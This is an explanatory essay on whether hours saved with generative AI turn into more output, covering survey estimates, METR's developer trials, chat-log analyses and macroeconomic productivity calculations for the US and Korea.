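# Why time saved with generative AI need not become more output

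## What a saved hour can turn into

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that writes text, computer code or other material on request. Many people who use it at work report that it saves them time. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate the saving in the United States at 2.2% of all hours worked by employed adults in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.4% at the end of 2024. But in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026), two economists at the Bank of Korea, asked Korean workers how much time they saved and how much more they produced, and found practically no relation between the two.

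AI can make a task quicker without anyone deciding to do more tasks, so whether output rises depends on how the freed time is used. A worker might do more of the same work, do different work, or take a longer break. Sometimes the worker has little choice, because the next person in the process can't take the work any faster.

### Time, output and productivity

A *time saving* is the hours a task would have taken without AI minus the hours it takes with AI. Outside an experiment, nobody observes the hours without AI, so surveys have to ask for them. Bick and colleagues ask people who used generative AI in their job in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same amount of work without it. People spend part of any saving writing prompts (the instructions to the AI), reading the output and fixing mistakes. The *net time saving* is what remains.

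*Output volume* is how much work someone completes in a given period, regardless of quality. Suh and Oh asked workers to treat their output before AI as 100 and give a number for their output now, so an answer of 120 means a fifth more work.

*Labour productivity* is output divided by hours worked. The same ratio appears in *Productivity Measures*, part of the methods handbook of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official US figures. Official statistics usually measure output as value added at constant prices, which is what businesses produce minus what they buy from other businesses, adjusted for inflation. A worker or a manager might instead measure output by counting reports.

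The hours are hard to measure because people don't work every minute they are at work. *On-the-job leisure* is paid time at work that a person doesn't spend working, and it was common before generative AI. In *Not Working at Work*, Burda, Genadek and Hamermesh (2016) studied diaries from 2003 to 2012 in which American employees accounted for a whole day. The employees spent nearly 7% of their time at the workplace, or 34 minutes a day, on something other than work, and about half of that was eating. Some of the eating was probably on unpaid lunch breaks, which don't count as on-the-job leisure. It therefore helps to separate *active hours*, when someone is working, from *paid hours*, which also include on-the-job leisure. Suh and Oh made a similar distinction when they asked for total weekly hours and then for the hours actually worked, without breaks and idle time.

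### Ten reports in forty hours

Suppose a worker with no slack in her 40-hour week writes 10 reports, each taking 4 hours. With AI, each report takes 3 hours, including prompting and checking, so she can write the same 10 reports in 30 hours and save 10 hours a week.

She could write more reports. At 3 hours each, the ten saved hours are enough for another 3.3, which makes 13.3 a week and raises her output volume by a third. This is probably what most people picture when they hear that AI saves time. But it only happens if there is material for more reports, somebody wants them, and she has a reason to write them.

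Or she could write her usual 10 and take the 10 spare hours as on-the-job leisure, spread over the week in slower mornings and longer chats. Her manager would receive the same work as before.

A worker who was stuck waiting would look much the same to the manager. Suppose she would happily write 13 reports a week, but a senior colleague has to approve each one and can only get through 10. The approval is then a *bottleneck*, the step whose capacity limits the output of the whole process. Suh, Oh and Yoon (2026), in *AI 도입은 생산성을 높이는가* ("Does AI adoption raise productivity?"), describe how drafting and analysis could speed up while decisions and approvals don't, so that the saved time turns into waiting or idling. The difference matters to an employer who wants to use the saved hours, because a bonus for every extra report might get a worker who is idling by choice to write more, but it wouldn't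 speed up approvals.

She might instead keep spending 4 hours on each report and use the fourth hour to improve it, for example by adding another source or doing a second round of checking beyond what the AI's mistakes require. She still produces 10 reports, and whether anyone is better off depends on whether the improvement helps her readers.

She could also spend the 10 hours on other tasks, such as answering clients or training a new colleague, which a count of reports would leave out. Her total output has still grown if clients value the answers, but not if the hours go to meetings that no one needed.

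Finally, she could write her 10 reports and go home, for a 30-hour week.

| What she does with the 10 hours | Reports | Paid hours | Active hours | Reports per active hour | Reports per paid hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before AI) | 10 | 40 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Writes more reports | 13.3 | 40 | 40 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Idles or waits | 10 | 40 | 30 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Improves the 10 reports | 10 | 40 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
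| Does other tasks | 10 | 40 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Works a shorter week, with paid hours cut to match | 10 | 30 | 30 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Real weeks will mix these uses. If she spends 5 of the 10 hours on further reports and idles for the other 5, she writes 11.7 reports. Economists would call the share of the time saving that ends up as additional output the *pass-through to output*. Here it is one half. It would be 1 if she wrote 13.3 reports and 0 if she stopped at 10.

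A question about time alone can't distinguish these cases. Bick and colleagues ask how many more hours workers would have needed to do the same work without AI. If she had written 10 reports and idled, she would answer "10 more hours". If she had written 13.3, she would have needed about 53 hours without AI, so she would answer "13 more hours". Both answers fall in the survey's top bracket, over 4 hours, even though her output rose only in the second case, by a third.

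### How efficiency, hours and output fit together

Output equals active hours multiplied by output per active hour. This is true by definition, and it leads to an equation for the changes. Write *s* for the cut in active hours, *e* for the gain in output per active hour and *g* for the growth in output, each as a share of its level before AI. Then

(1 + *g*) = (1 + *e*)(1 − *s*)

The equation involves no theory of how people behave. Anyone who knows two of the three numbers can work out the third.

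If she stops at 10 reports, her active hours fall from 40 to 30, so *s* is 25% and *g* is zero. Then 1 = (1 + *e*) × 0.75, which makes *e* 33%. If she works all 40 hours, she writes 13.3 reports instead of 10. Then *s* is zero and *g* = *e* = 33%. She is a third more productive per active hour in both cases, but in the first she writes no extra reports. If she spends half the saved time writing more reports, *s* is 12.5% and she writes about 17% more, because 1.333 × 0.875 is 1.167.

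The time saved on each report is easy to confuse with *s*. AI cuts the time for each report by a quarter whatever she does next, whereas *s* is the fall in her active hours over the whole week, which in this example can be anything from zero to 25%. A 25% cut in time also raises output per hour by 33%, not 25%, because she produces the same output in three quarters of the hours. The difference hardly matters when savings are small. For example, cutting the time by 4% raises output per hour by 4.2%.

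The equation's accuracy also depends on how output is measured. If she uses the time to improve her 10 reports, she works 40 active hours and the count stays at 10, so *s* and *g* are both zero and *e* must be too, as if AI had made no difference. If somebody could show that the better reports were worth 20% more, *g* and *e* would both be 20%. The same problem arises with the clients she answered and the colleague she trained.

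Official productivity figures are calculated the same way, but with the official count of hours instead of active hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that in American wholesale trade in 2021, output grew by 8.7% and hours worked by 2.8%. Dividing 1.087 by 1.028 gives 1.057, which matches the published 5.7% rise in labour productivity.

### What official statistics pick up

Swapping active hours for paid hours changes the picture. Ten reports in 40 paid hours is the same ratio as before AI, however quickly she wrote them. Output per paid hour rises only if output grows or paid hours fall. Paid hours can fall because she moves to a 30-hour contract, or because her employer finds that three people with AI can write what four used to write and lets the fourth go. (Whether the wider economy then produces more depends on what the fourth person does next.)

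Statisticians try to measure "hours worked", which fall between paid hours and active hours. The International Conference of Labour Statisticians' *Resolution Concerning the Measurement of Working Time* (2008), a draft international standard, excludes paid leave and meal breaks but counts short rests, such as for coffee or prayer, and short spells on stand-by when a machine breaks down or supplies run out. In the US, the Bureau of Labor Statistics starts from the hours that employers pay for and subtracts vacation, holidays and sick leave. An idle hour at one's desk isn't leave, so it still counts. If our worker idles for 10 hours a week, then, official labour productivity doesn't change, even though her output per active hour has risen by a third.

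It is hard to say how much this could matter in practice, but the 2008 financial crisis offers a rough precedent. Burda and colleagues recalculated American productivity for the years around the crisis, counting only the time people at work actually spent working. People spent more of their time at work not working when unemployment was high, so by this measure the rise in productivity between late 2006 and early 2010 was larger than in the official series, by up to 25% in their estimates. If AI led to more on-the-job leisure across the economy, official figures would understate the gain in efficiency in the same way.

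It is debatable whether that would be a fault in the statistics. The employer has paid for 40 hours and received 10 reports, just as before, so a measure of what the economy gets out of its working time should arguably not change. Suh and Oh argue that the worker has still gained an easier week for the same pay, and that standard productivity figures leave this out.

A shorter week should be simpler, since hours worked fall. If her employer cuts her contract to 30 hours and she still writes 10 reports, measured productivity rises by a third. This gain would not appear in output per worker, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes most countries can calculate, because her output is still 10 reports a week. But she may just start leaving early on full pay. The Bureau explained in 2022 that its main survey asks employers to report salaried staff at their standard workweek, so her employer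 would go on reporting 40 hours. The Bureau uses other surveys to correct for paid leave and unpaid extra work, but an afternoon taken off informally is neither, so much of that time may still be counted as hours worked.

For the output side of the ratio, the Bureau calculates business output by subtracting general government and nonprofit institutions from gross domestic product. If our worker is a civil servant, her 3.3 extra reports can't raise this measure directly. If she works for a consultancy that sells reports, they raise it once clients buy them. If she writes for her own managers, the reports raise it only if they lead the firm to sell more or buy less from suppliers. When clients pay more for better reports, measured output rises only if statisticians attribute the higher price to higher quality. Otherwise, they treat the increase as inflation and remove it.

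## How time savings are measured and how far reports can be wrong

Researchers estimate how long a task would have taken without AI by asking workers to guess, by running experiments that randomize when people may use AI, or by having an AI model estimate it from chat logs. The results range from an 80% cut in task time to a 19% increase.

### Asking workers

Bick and colleagues ask about extra hours in the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of American adults aged 18 to 64. Respondents first give the hours they worked last week, and AI users then choose a range for the extra hours.

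The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) gives the answers for November 2024. Among people who had used AI for work in the past week, 33.0% said it saved them an hour or less, 26.4% said two hours, 20.1% three hours and 20.5% four hours or more. That averages 5.4% of their working hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Non-users count as saving nothing, so the average for all workers was only 1.4%. (The economists also turned this into an estimated 1.1% gain in productivity, which takes further assumptions.)

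The time saved across all workers reached 1.8% of work hours in the second quarter of 2025, 2.0% at the end of that year, and 2.2% in each of the first two quarters of 2026. This growth seems to come mostly from more people using AI, rather than from each user saving more time. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* If users and non-users work similar hours, each user was saving about 5.5% of the week, almost the same as in 2024.

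That is surprising, given how much AI models improved in between. Perhaps people who started later have less use for AI than early adopters did. The answer bands could also hide some of the growth, because the top band includes both someone who saves 5 hours and someone who saves 20.

The same blog post estimates that people used AI in 6.3% of working hours. Together with the 2.2% of time saved, this implies that an hour of work with AI replaces about an hour and 20 minutes without it. So, by workers' own answers, AI reduces the time needed for the work they use it on by roughly a quarter.

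The survey has ordinary problems with sampling and question order. The respondents come from a commercial panel of about 15 million people, which isn't a random sample, so the economists weight the answers to match the working-age population. Bick, Blandin and Deming describe an experiment on question order in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. When the survey first asked people whether they had heard of generative AI, 79.6% said they had, against 88.4% when it began by asking whether they used it. Some people who got the first version may have guessed that saying no would get them fewer questions. The economists raised their 2024 estimates of use by 5 to 6 percentage points as a result.

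Weighting can't correct the estimate if most people misjudge the extra hours, though. The question should give a net time saving, because the hours someone worked last week already include any prompting and checking. But a person may remember the minute it took to generate a draft and forget the half hour they spent fixing it.

### METR's randomised trial

An experiment can show how far off such guesses are. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers. The developers worked on large open-source projects, whose code is public, and had contributed to them for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR paid them $150 an hour.

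Each developer listed real tasks their project needed, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. They recorded their screens and reported how long they spent on each task, including any changes a reviewer asked for.

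No task gets done twice in this design, but the coin flip makes the two groups of tasks similar on average, so the tasks without AI show roughly how long the others would have taken. By chance the AI tasks were slightly harder, going by the developers' own predictions, and the researchers adjusted for this. (Without the adjustment, the AI tasks took 34% longer.)

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. At those rates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, but the developers would believe it had taken 48. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning researchers 38%.

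The developers' predictions for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell a long task from a short one. But they misjudged how AI affected the time a task took.

This result does not establish that AI slows developers down in general. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown could have been tiny. The developers also knew their projects, which averaged over a million lines of code, far better than the AI did. The tools are now well out of date, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalising to other settings. The more lasting result is that people who had just spent weeks using AI on their own work got the direction of its effect wrong.

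The measured times were also self-reported, but reporting how long a task took is much easier than guessing how long it would have taken under other conditions. The researchers could compare many of the reported times with screen recordings.

### Forgotten minutes and easier work

The recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output, and doing nothing visible on the screen. Waiting took about 4% of their time, and reviewing and cleaning up AI output about 9%. This time comes in small pieces, which probably makes it easy to forget.

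Failed attempts may be even easier to forget because they leave nothing in the finished code. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one reported wasting at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and solving it by hand. Another participant, Philipp Burckhardt, later wrote that AI "might not have helped me as much as I anticipated" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*).

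People may also mistake less effort for less time. Some of the developers told METR that working with AI was less tiring, and most kept using Cursor after the study ended. Becker and colleagues call this "trading speed for ease", but couldn't tell whether it contributed to the slowdown. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which the coding assistant GitHub Copilot didn't necessarily shorten tasks, but participants preferred using it because it gave them a starting point. In the paper's own study of 22 developers at the software company SAP, Copilot's code suggestions and its chat each made work more efficient and made it feel lighter. If the two effects often occur together, it's natural to infer one from the other. Easier work benefits the worker, but it doesn't free time for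 anything else unless it also takes less time.

Developers sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues also report on an experiment in which developers wrote a simple web server. Those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster than those without, but the developers underestimated how much it had helped. Becker and colleagues point out that this was a basic task, of a kind that probably appears many times in AI models' training data. Perhaps the developers spent little time fixing the code, and so had little of that time to forget. Each developer also did the task only once, either with Copilot or without, so they had nothing to compare it with.

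It's safer to treat self-reported time savings as noisy and probably too high on average, by an unknown amount, than to correct other surveys by subtracting the 39 points by which METR's developers were off. That subtraction would turn American workers' reported savings into losses, based on 16 programmers working in code they knew very well. Most workplaces have no better numbers than self-reports. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 204 software practitioners, found that most teams don't use objective measures of productivity.

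### The follow-up, and the developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates alongside the original one:

| | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
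| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign here means that tasks took less time, though METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" could be mistaken for a slowdown. The estimate for the original developers went from 19% slower to 18% faster, although *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the follow-up as leaving it "essentially unchanged". But both of the new intervals include zero, so these numbers alone don't establish that AI saved time.

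METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than measured, because some developers and tasks were missing from the data. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI would save her 5 hours out of 20. But if she is unwilling to do the first five by hand, she won't submit them to an experiment that might randomly assign her to do so. The researchers then see only the other five and measure a saving of zero.

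In METR's second study, between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Other developers declined to take part, and they gave up less money by refusing because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some who did take part were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

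METR therefore treats its estimates as a likely lower bound, and as "only very weak evidence" of how much AI's effect had grown. It adds that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, starts from an overall speedup of about 6% and reaches about 20% after allowing for the missing tasks and developers. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favor a high estimate, so 20% isn't a best guess.

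The refusals are evidence that developers value AI, but they don't show why. One developer compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The developer may have meant speed or comfort, and the first trial showed that developers can't always tell which they are getting. Still, METR's interviews and the direction of the new results both suggest that AI was saving these developers time by early 2026, and I see no good reason in the data to doubt it.

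Some developers now set an AI agent to work on one task and do something else while it runs, which makes time savings harder to measure. This problem will probably get worse. If developers count the whole wait as time spent on the task, the saving looks too small. If they don't, they have to judge how their attention was divided, which is hard to do accurately. An experiment that times one task after another will also miss any benefit of running several at once.

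### Estimating time from chat logs

Studying chat logs costs much less than running experiments, and nobody has to give up AI. For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic had its model Claude read 100,000 of its conversations with users. For each one, Claude estimated how many hours a competent professional would need to do the work without AI, and how many minutes the user had spent on it. By its estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%. At the extreme, it estimated that some curriculum planning would have taken 4.5 hours without AI and took 11 minutes with it.

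Both times in this comparison are a model's guesses, including the time the user actually spent. Claude can't see work done after the chat, such as checking facts or rewriting the text, and Anthropic acknowledges that this probably makes the savings look too large. For example, an 80% saving on a 90-minute task leaves 18 minutes of work. If the user then spends another 30 minutes on corrections, the saving drops to 47%.

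Anthropic tested Claude's estimates of time without AI on 1,000 software tasks whose actual times were on record. Claude ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers had (a correlation of 0.44, against 0.50), although it saw only a title and a description. But it tended to overestimate, especially for short tasks. Anthropic couldn't use this test to check the estimates of time with AI.

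AI also sometimes fails at the task, and then it may save no time. *Anthropic Economic Index*, a summary of the company's later analysis of 2 million conversations, reports that more complex tasks showed larger speedups but lower success rates. Accounting for failures lowered Anthropic's projection of how much AI would add to annual US productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points to about 1.0, according to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Productivity*.

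METR (2026) tried a similar method on 5,305 logs from seven of its own technical staff, who were using Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software. It improved on Anthropic's approach by using the logs to work out how long the work took with AI, counting every ten-minute window in which the person typed a message. This count could still miss time spent only reading or testing the result. METR had a model estimate how long the work would have taken without AI and told it to count failed work as zero.

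By this measure, staff did their tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. The METR researcher who ran the analysis considers these numbers a soft upper bound on the real gain. In most of the 34 cases that also had a human estimate, the model estimated a longer time. When several staff members estimated their own speedups, every answer was below the figure from the logs, although self-reports can look too high when compared with an experiment.

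The logs also cover only the work that people chose to do with AI. Someone who codes four times as fast for 4 hours and then sits in meetings for 4 hours does in 8 hours what would otherwise take 20, so the speedup over the whole day is 2.5 times, not 4.

### Work that nobody would have done by hand

Suppose an analyst has AI draw a chart for a report. It takes her 10 minutes, and by hand it would have taken 2 hours and 10 minutes, so she reports "two hours saved". But without AI she would never have drawn the chart, so she has 10 minutes less for other work, rather than two hours more.

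She has gained a chart, which may well be worth more than 10 minutes of her time but probably isn't worth 2 hours and 10 minutes, or she would have been willing to draw it by hand. The two hours still count as a time saving, but they can't be turned into further output because she would never have spent them on the chart.

Reports of time saved may often include work that wouldn't have been done without AI. METR checked eight pieces of work by one staff member and found that 3.5 of them wouldn't have happened without AI. These made up about 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken by hand. METR also cites an internal Anthropic survey in which staff said they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work. Experiments can mostly avoid this problem by fixing the list of tasks before anyone knows whether they can use AI. METR's trials did this, although some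 developers in the second one said that AI had changed what they chose to work on.

Surveys can ask about value as well as speed. METR (2026) did this with 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of their week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, while AI makes no difference to the rest of their work. They have done 3.9 weeks' worth of work in one week (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), but if the website hardly matters, they have produced little more of value than before.

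The answers about value may be too high as well. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of 10 times or more. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. Its own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so respondents may be unusual. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

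METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures how quickly the company's models improve instead of how quickly its staff finish tasks. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these findings. Measuring results directly avoids counting charts that nobody needed, but METR still had to estimate how fast the models would have improved if the staff had worked without AI, which it couldn't observe.

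## Turning hours saved into a productivity estimate

Bick and colleagues estimated from the November 2024 survey that generative AI could have raised American productivity by 1.1%. Economists at the Bank of Korea started from a similar saving in hours and got about 1.0% for Korea. Both estimates rely on reported hours and economic theory, and use no data on how much people produced.

### The American calculation

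The first step is to spread the users' savings over the whole workforce. Users saved 5.4% of their hours. About 26% of employed people used AI for their job, and 26% of 5.4% is 1.4%. (The original paper put weekly users at only 23% of workers, which would give 1.2%. Bick and colleagues later revised that to 27%, which gives 1.5%.)

Next, the economists weight each saved hour by the worker's wage. They assume that pay is proportional to what a worker produces per hour, so an hour saved by someone who earns $60 an hour counts three times as much as one saved by someone who earns $20. Suppose a firm employs one of each for 40 hours a week, and AI saves the better-paid worker 4 hours. The saving is 5% of the firm's hours but 7.5% of its wage bill. AI users earn more than average, so the weighting raises the national figure from 1.4% to 1.9%.

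The last step needs a production function, an equation that relates output to what goes into making it. Bick and colleagues use a standard one called Cobb-Douglas:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital (such as buildings and computers), *L* is hours of labour weighted by wages, and *A* is how productively the economy combines capital and labour. The exponent 1−α is the *labour share*, the part of production costs that goes to workers. The economists set it at 0.57, a figure from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that is adjusted for which work AI affects.

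If workers put all the saved time back into production, *L* grows by 1.9%. With *K* and *A* unchanged, output is multiplied by 1.019^0.57, or 1.011. For changes this small, you can simply multiply 1.9% by 0.57, which gives 1.1%. Hours worked haven't changed, so labour productivity also rises by 1.1%. Skipping the wage step and multiplying 1.4% by 0.57 would give 0.8% instead.

Output grows by less than labour because the extra labour uses the same buildings and computers. Assuming that capital stays fixed is reasonable in the short run. If firms later invested enough for capital to grow as fast as output, the gain would approach the full 1.9%.

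Reported savings have grown since then, to 2.2% of all hours in the second quarter of 2026. If weighting by wages still raises the figure by the same proportion, these steps now give an estimate of about 1.7%. This update is rough because AI use may have since spread to lower-paid workers. Without wage weighting, the estimate would be 1.3%.

### The Korean calculation

Kim, Oh and Suh first published the Korean estimate in *Rapid Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Its Productivity Effects* (2025). Suh and colleagues repeated it in June 2026 using the same mid-2025 survey, so the 2026 figure isn't a new measurement. Users saved 3.8% of their hours, and 37.4% of workers had used AI in the past week, which again comes to 1.4% of all hours.

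Suh and colleagues also use a production function for the last step. Their 2026 note doesn't give the labour share. If they didn't weight hours by wages, it must be about 0.7 to turn a 1.4% time saving into a 1.0% productivity gain. If they did, it must be lower. With Acemoglu's labour share of 0.57, for example, the wage-weighted saving would have to be about 1.75%.

| | United States, November 2024 | Korea, mid-2025 |
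|---|---|---|
| Time saved, share of users' hours | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| Time saved, share of all hours | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Same, weighted by wages | 1.9% | – |
| Labour share | 0.57 | about 0.7, if unweighted |
| Potential productivity gain | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Suh and colleagues note that Korea's GDP grew by 3.9% between the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the second quarter of 2025, and that in theory AI could account for 1.0 percentage point of this, or about a quarter. But they didn't use GDP to calculate the 1.0%, so the comparison gives a sense of scale but isn't evidence that AI contributed to the growth.

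### If only some of the hours go back

Both results depend on the assumption that every saved hour goes back into production. Bick and colleagues build it into their model, in which a worker who saves two hours supplies two more hours of labour. Suh and colleagues call it a strong assumption and say their 1.0% estimate is therefore an upper bound.

It's easy to relax. Write *p* for the pass-through to output, a number from 0 to 1. Then

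productivity gain ≈ *p* × labour share × time saving

where the time saving is a share of all hours, weighted by wages if the data allow. For Korea, the gain is 1.0% if *p* is 1, 0.3% if *p* is 0.3, and nothing if *p* is 0. The American figure shrinks in the same way, to about 0.3% if *p* is 0.3.

The estimate depends more on *p* than on any other input. Using a labour share of 0.7 would raise the American estimate from 1.1% to 1.3%, and dropping the wage weights would lower it to 0.8%. Changing *p* can put it anywhere between zero and 1.1%. A question about time saved does not measure *p*, so the 1.1% and 1.0% are best read as potential gains.

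Bick and colleagues had reason to doubt that *p* was close to 1. They cite a finding that only 5.4% of American firms had formally adopted generative AI by February 2024, far below the share of workers using it later that year. An employer who doesn't know that a job has become quicker has no reason to expect more work, so the worker can take the time saved as on-the-job leisure.

The pass-through could also change as savings grow. Samil Oh, one of the Korean economists, said workers hadn't yet saved enough time for companies to change their policies or ways of working, according to Asia Business Daily's *51.8% of Korean Workers Have Used Generative AI for Work*. The average user saved an hour and a half a week, or 18 minutes a day, and a manager would find that hard to reassign even if she knew about it. Oh expected companies to start thinking about the saved time if it reached 5 or 10 hours.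 If he's right, a low pass-through today would be a poor guide to the pass-through from a larger saving.

The 1.0% is an upper bound only on what these hours could add with today's capital. AI might also improve the quality of work or make new products possible, and a count of saved hours would include neither.

### What another hour is worth

An hour that does go back to work may still add less than an average hour. Suppose an analyst's work is worth $100 an hour to her firm on average, and AI saves her two hours a week. If she was already doing the most useful things first, the next job on her list will be less useful. Perhaps it is tidying the client database, which is worth $40 an hour. The calculations above would count $200 of extra output, but the firm gets $80. (If she had been turning clients away for lack of time, the two hours could be worth the full $200 or more.)

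This matters more when a few people save a lot of time than when everyone saves a little. Suh and Oh found that about half of Korean users saved little or no time. Since the average was 3.8%, the other half must have saved roughly 7% or 8%, about three hours in a 40-hour week. Someone with three spare hours has to go further down her list of tasks than someone with the average of one and a half.

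The savings are also concentrated within each person's job. Suh and Oh found that a single task accounted for about 70% of a typical user's saving. A worker could use the time to do more of that task, but a client who needed one draft of a contract probably won't pay much for a second. The worker might do better to spend the time on work that AI can't do, if there is more of it to do.

Something similar happens across occupations. In the American survey, people in computing, mathematics and management saved between 2.1% and 2.5% of their hours, while people in personal services saved 0.4%. The extra labour is therefore disproportionately programming and management. Bick and colleagues treat all labour as interchangeable once they have adjusted for wages, so in their model it makes no difference if the economy gets a lot more programming and hardly any more childcare. They acknowledge that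 the gain would be smaller if one kind of work couldn't easily replace another.

A later model by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in the Labor Market*, deals with part of this problem. It divides each job into work that AI can do and work that it can't, and lets workers choose how to split their time. When AI speeds up the first kind, the effect on the split depends on whether the two kinds of work need each other or can replace each other. If every draft needs a client meeting, faster drafting leads to more time in meetings, but if a good draft can replace a meeting, workers spend more of their time drafting. The economists haven't yet estimated which is closer to the truth, so for now they assume an intermediate case in which the split stays the same.

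A preliminary estimate based on 2025 data is a productivity gain of 2.0%, or 1.2% after adjusting for the labour share. In the six occupations that AI affects most, which include computing, management and law, each unit of work becomes less valuable because the economy has more of it. Most people in these jobs produce more, but about half of them end up with lower wages.

The model still can't show whether saved time becomes output, because its workers spend all their time on one kind of work or the other and none of it idle.

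### Acemoglu's shortcut

Acemoglu estimated the effect of AI without asking anyone how much time they had saved. He used a result called Hulten's theorem, after the economist Charles Hulten. When some tasks become cheaper, it implies that

productivity gain ≈ cost share of the affected tasks × average cost saving

Suppose drafting makes up 5% of a firm's costs, and AI makes drafting 30% cheaper. The firm can now produce the same output for 1.5% less (0.05 × 0.30). If it spends the savings as productively as the rest of its budget, its output rises by about 1.5%. Drafting's small share of costs limits the gain. Even if AI made drafting free, a firm that kept doing the same amount of it would save only 5%.

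According to Bick and colleagues' summary, Acemoglu used expert assessments of which tasks AI could do to estimate that it could profitably be used for 4.6% of all tasks, weighted by wages. He took an average labour cost saving of 27% from experiments. Labour is only part of a task's cost, so the calculation again includes the labour share, and 0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57 gives a productivity gain of 0.7%. He expected this gain to arrive gradually over ten years.

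The American survey estimate fits the same formula. Bick and colleagues put the wage-weighted share of hours spent using AI at 5.7%, and calculate that each of those hours was 33% more productive. Multiplying 0.057 by 0.33 and 0.57 gives 1.1%. Their estimate is higher than Acemoglu's partly because their figure for the saving is larger and partly because their figure for AI use is. With his 27% saving, their estimate would fall to 0.9%.

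The 33% is close to the 27% from experiments, which is mildly reassuring but not a strong check. Bick and colleagues didn't measure the 33% separately, but calculated it by dividing the 1.9% saving by the 5.7% of hours spent using AI. That share of hours is uncertain because people reported their AI use in broad ranges. Before weighting by wages, the share could be between 1.3% and 5.4%. With a saving of 1.4% of hours, the extra productivity in each hour of AI use could then be between 26% and 108%.

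Acemoglu's ten-year estimate of 4.6% of tasks now looks too low. By the second quarter of 2026, about two years into that period, Americans were already using AI in an estimated 6.3% of their working hours. A share of hours isn't quite the same as a share of tasks, but it would be surprising if AI use stopped growing at this level.

Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, and it can understate the effects of large ones. Suppose drafting makes up 5% of a firm's costs and becomes 80% cheaper. If the firm kept the same mix of work, its costs would fall by 4% (0.05 × 0.80). But it would probably use more drafting and less of something more expensive, and could save more. With a Cobb-Douglas production function, it would save 7.7%.

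Workers' survey answers tend to give too high a figure, because they use the new mix of work and count things like the analyst's chart in the previous section at the time they would have taken by hand. The rule gives too low a figure if it uses the old mix. Both errors would remain even if everyone reported their time accurately and put all the time they saved back into production.

The theorem also assumes an efficient economy, in which labour and capital are already in their best uses and anything AI frees up moves to a use of equal value. On-the-job leisure violates this assumption. If the firm's staff draft 30% faster and rest in the time saved, the wage bill and output stay the same, and the predicted 1.5% gain never appears. The same is true if they spend that time waiting for approvals. Other inefficiencies can make the gain larger than predicted. For example, a firm with little competition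 may charge far more than its costs and produce too little, so its extra output is worth more than it costs to make.

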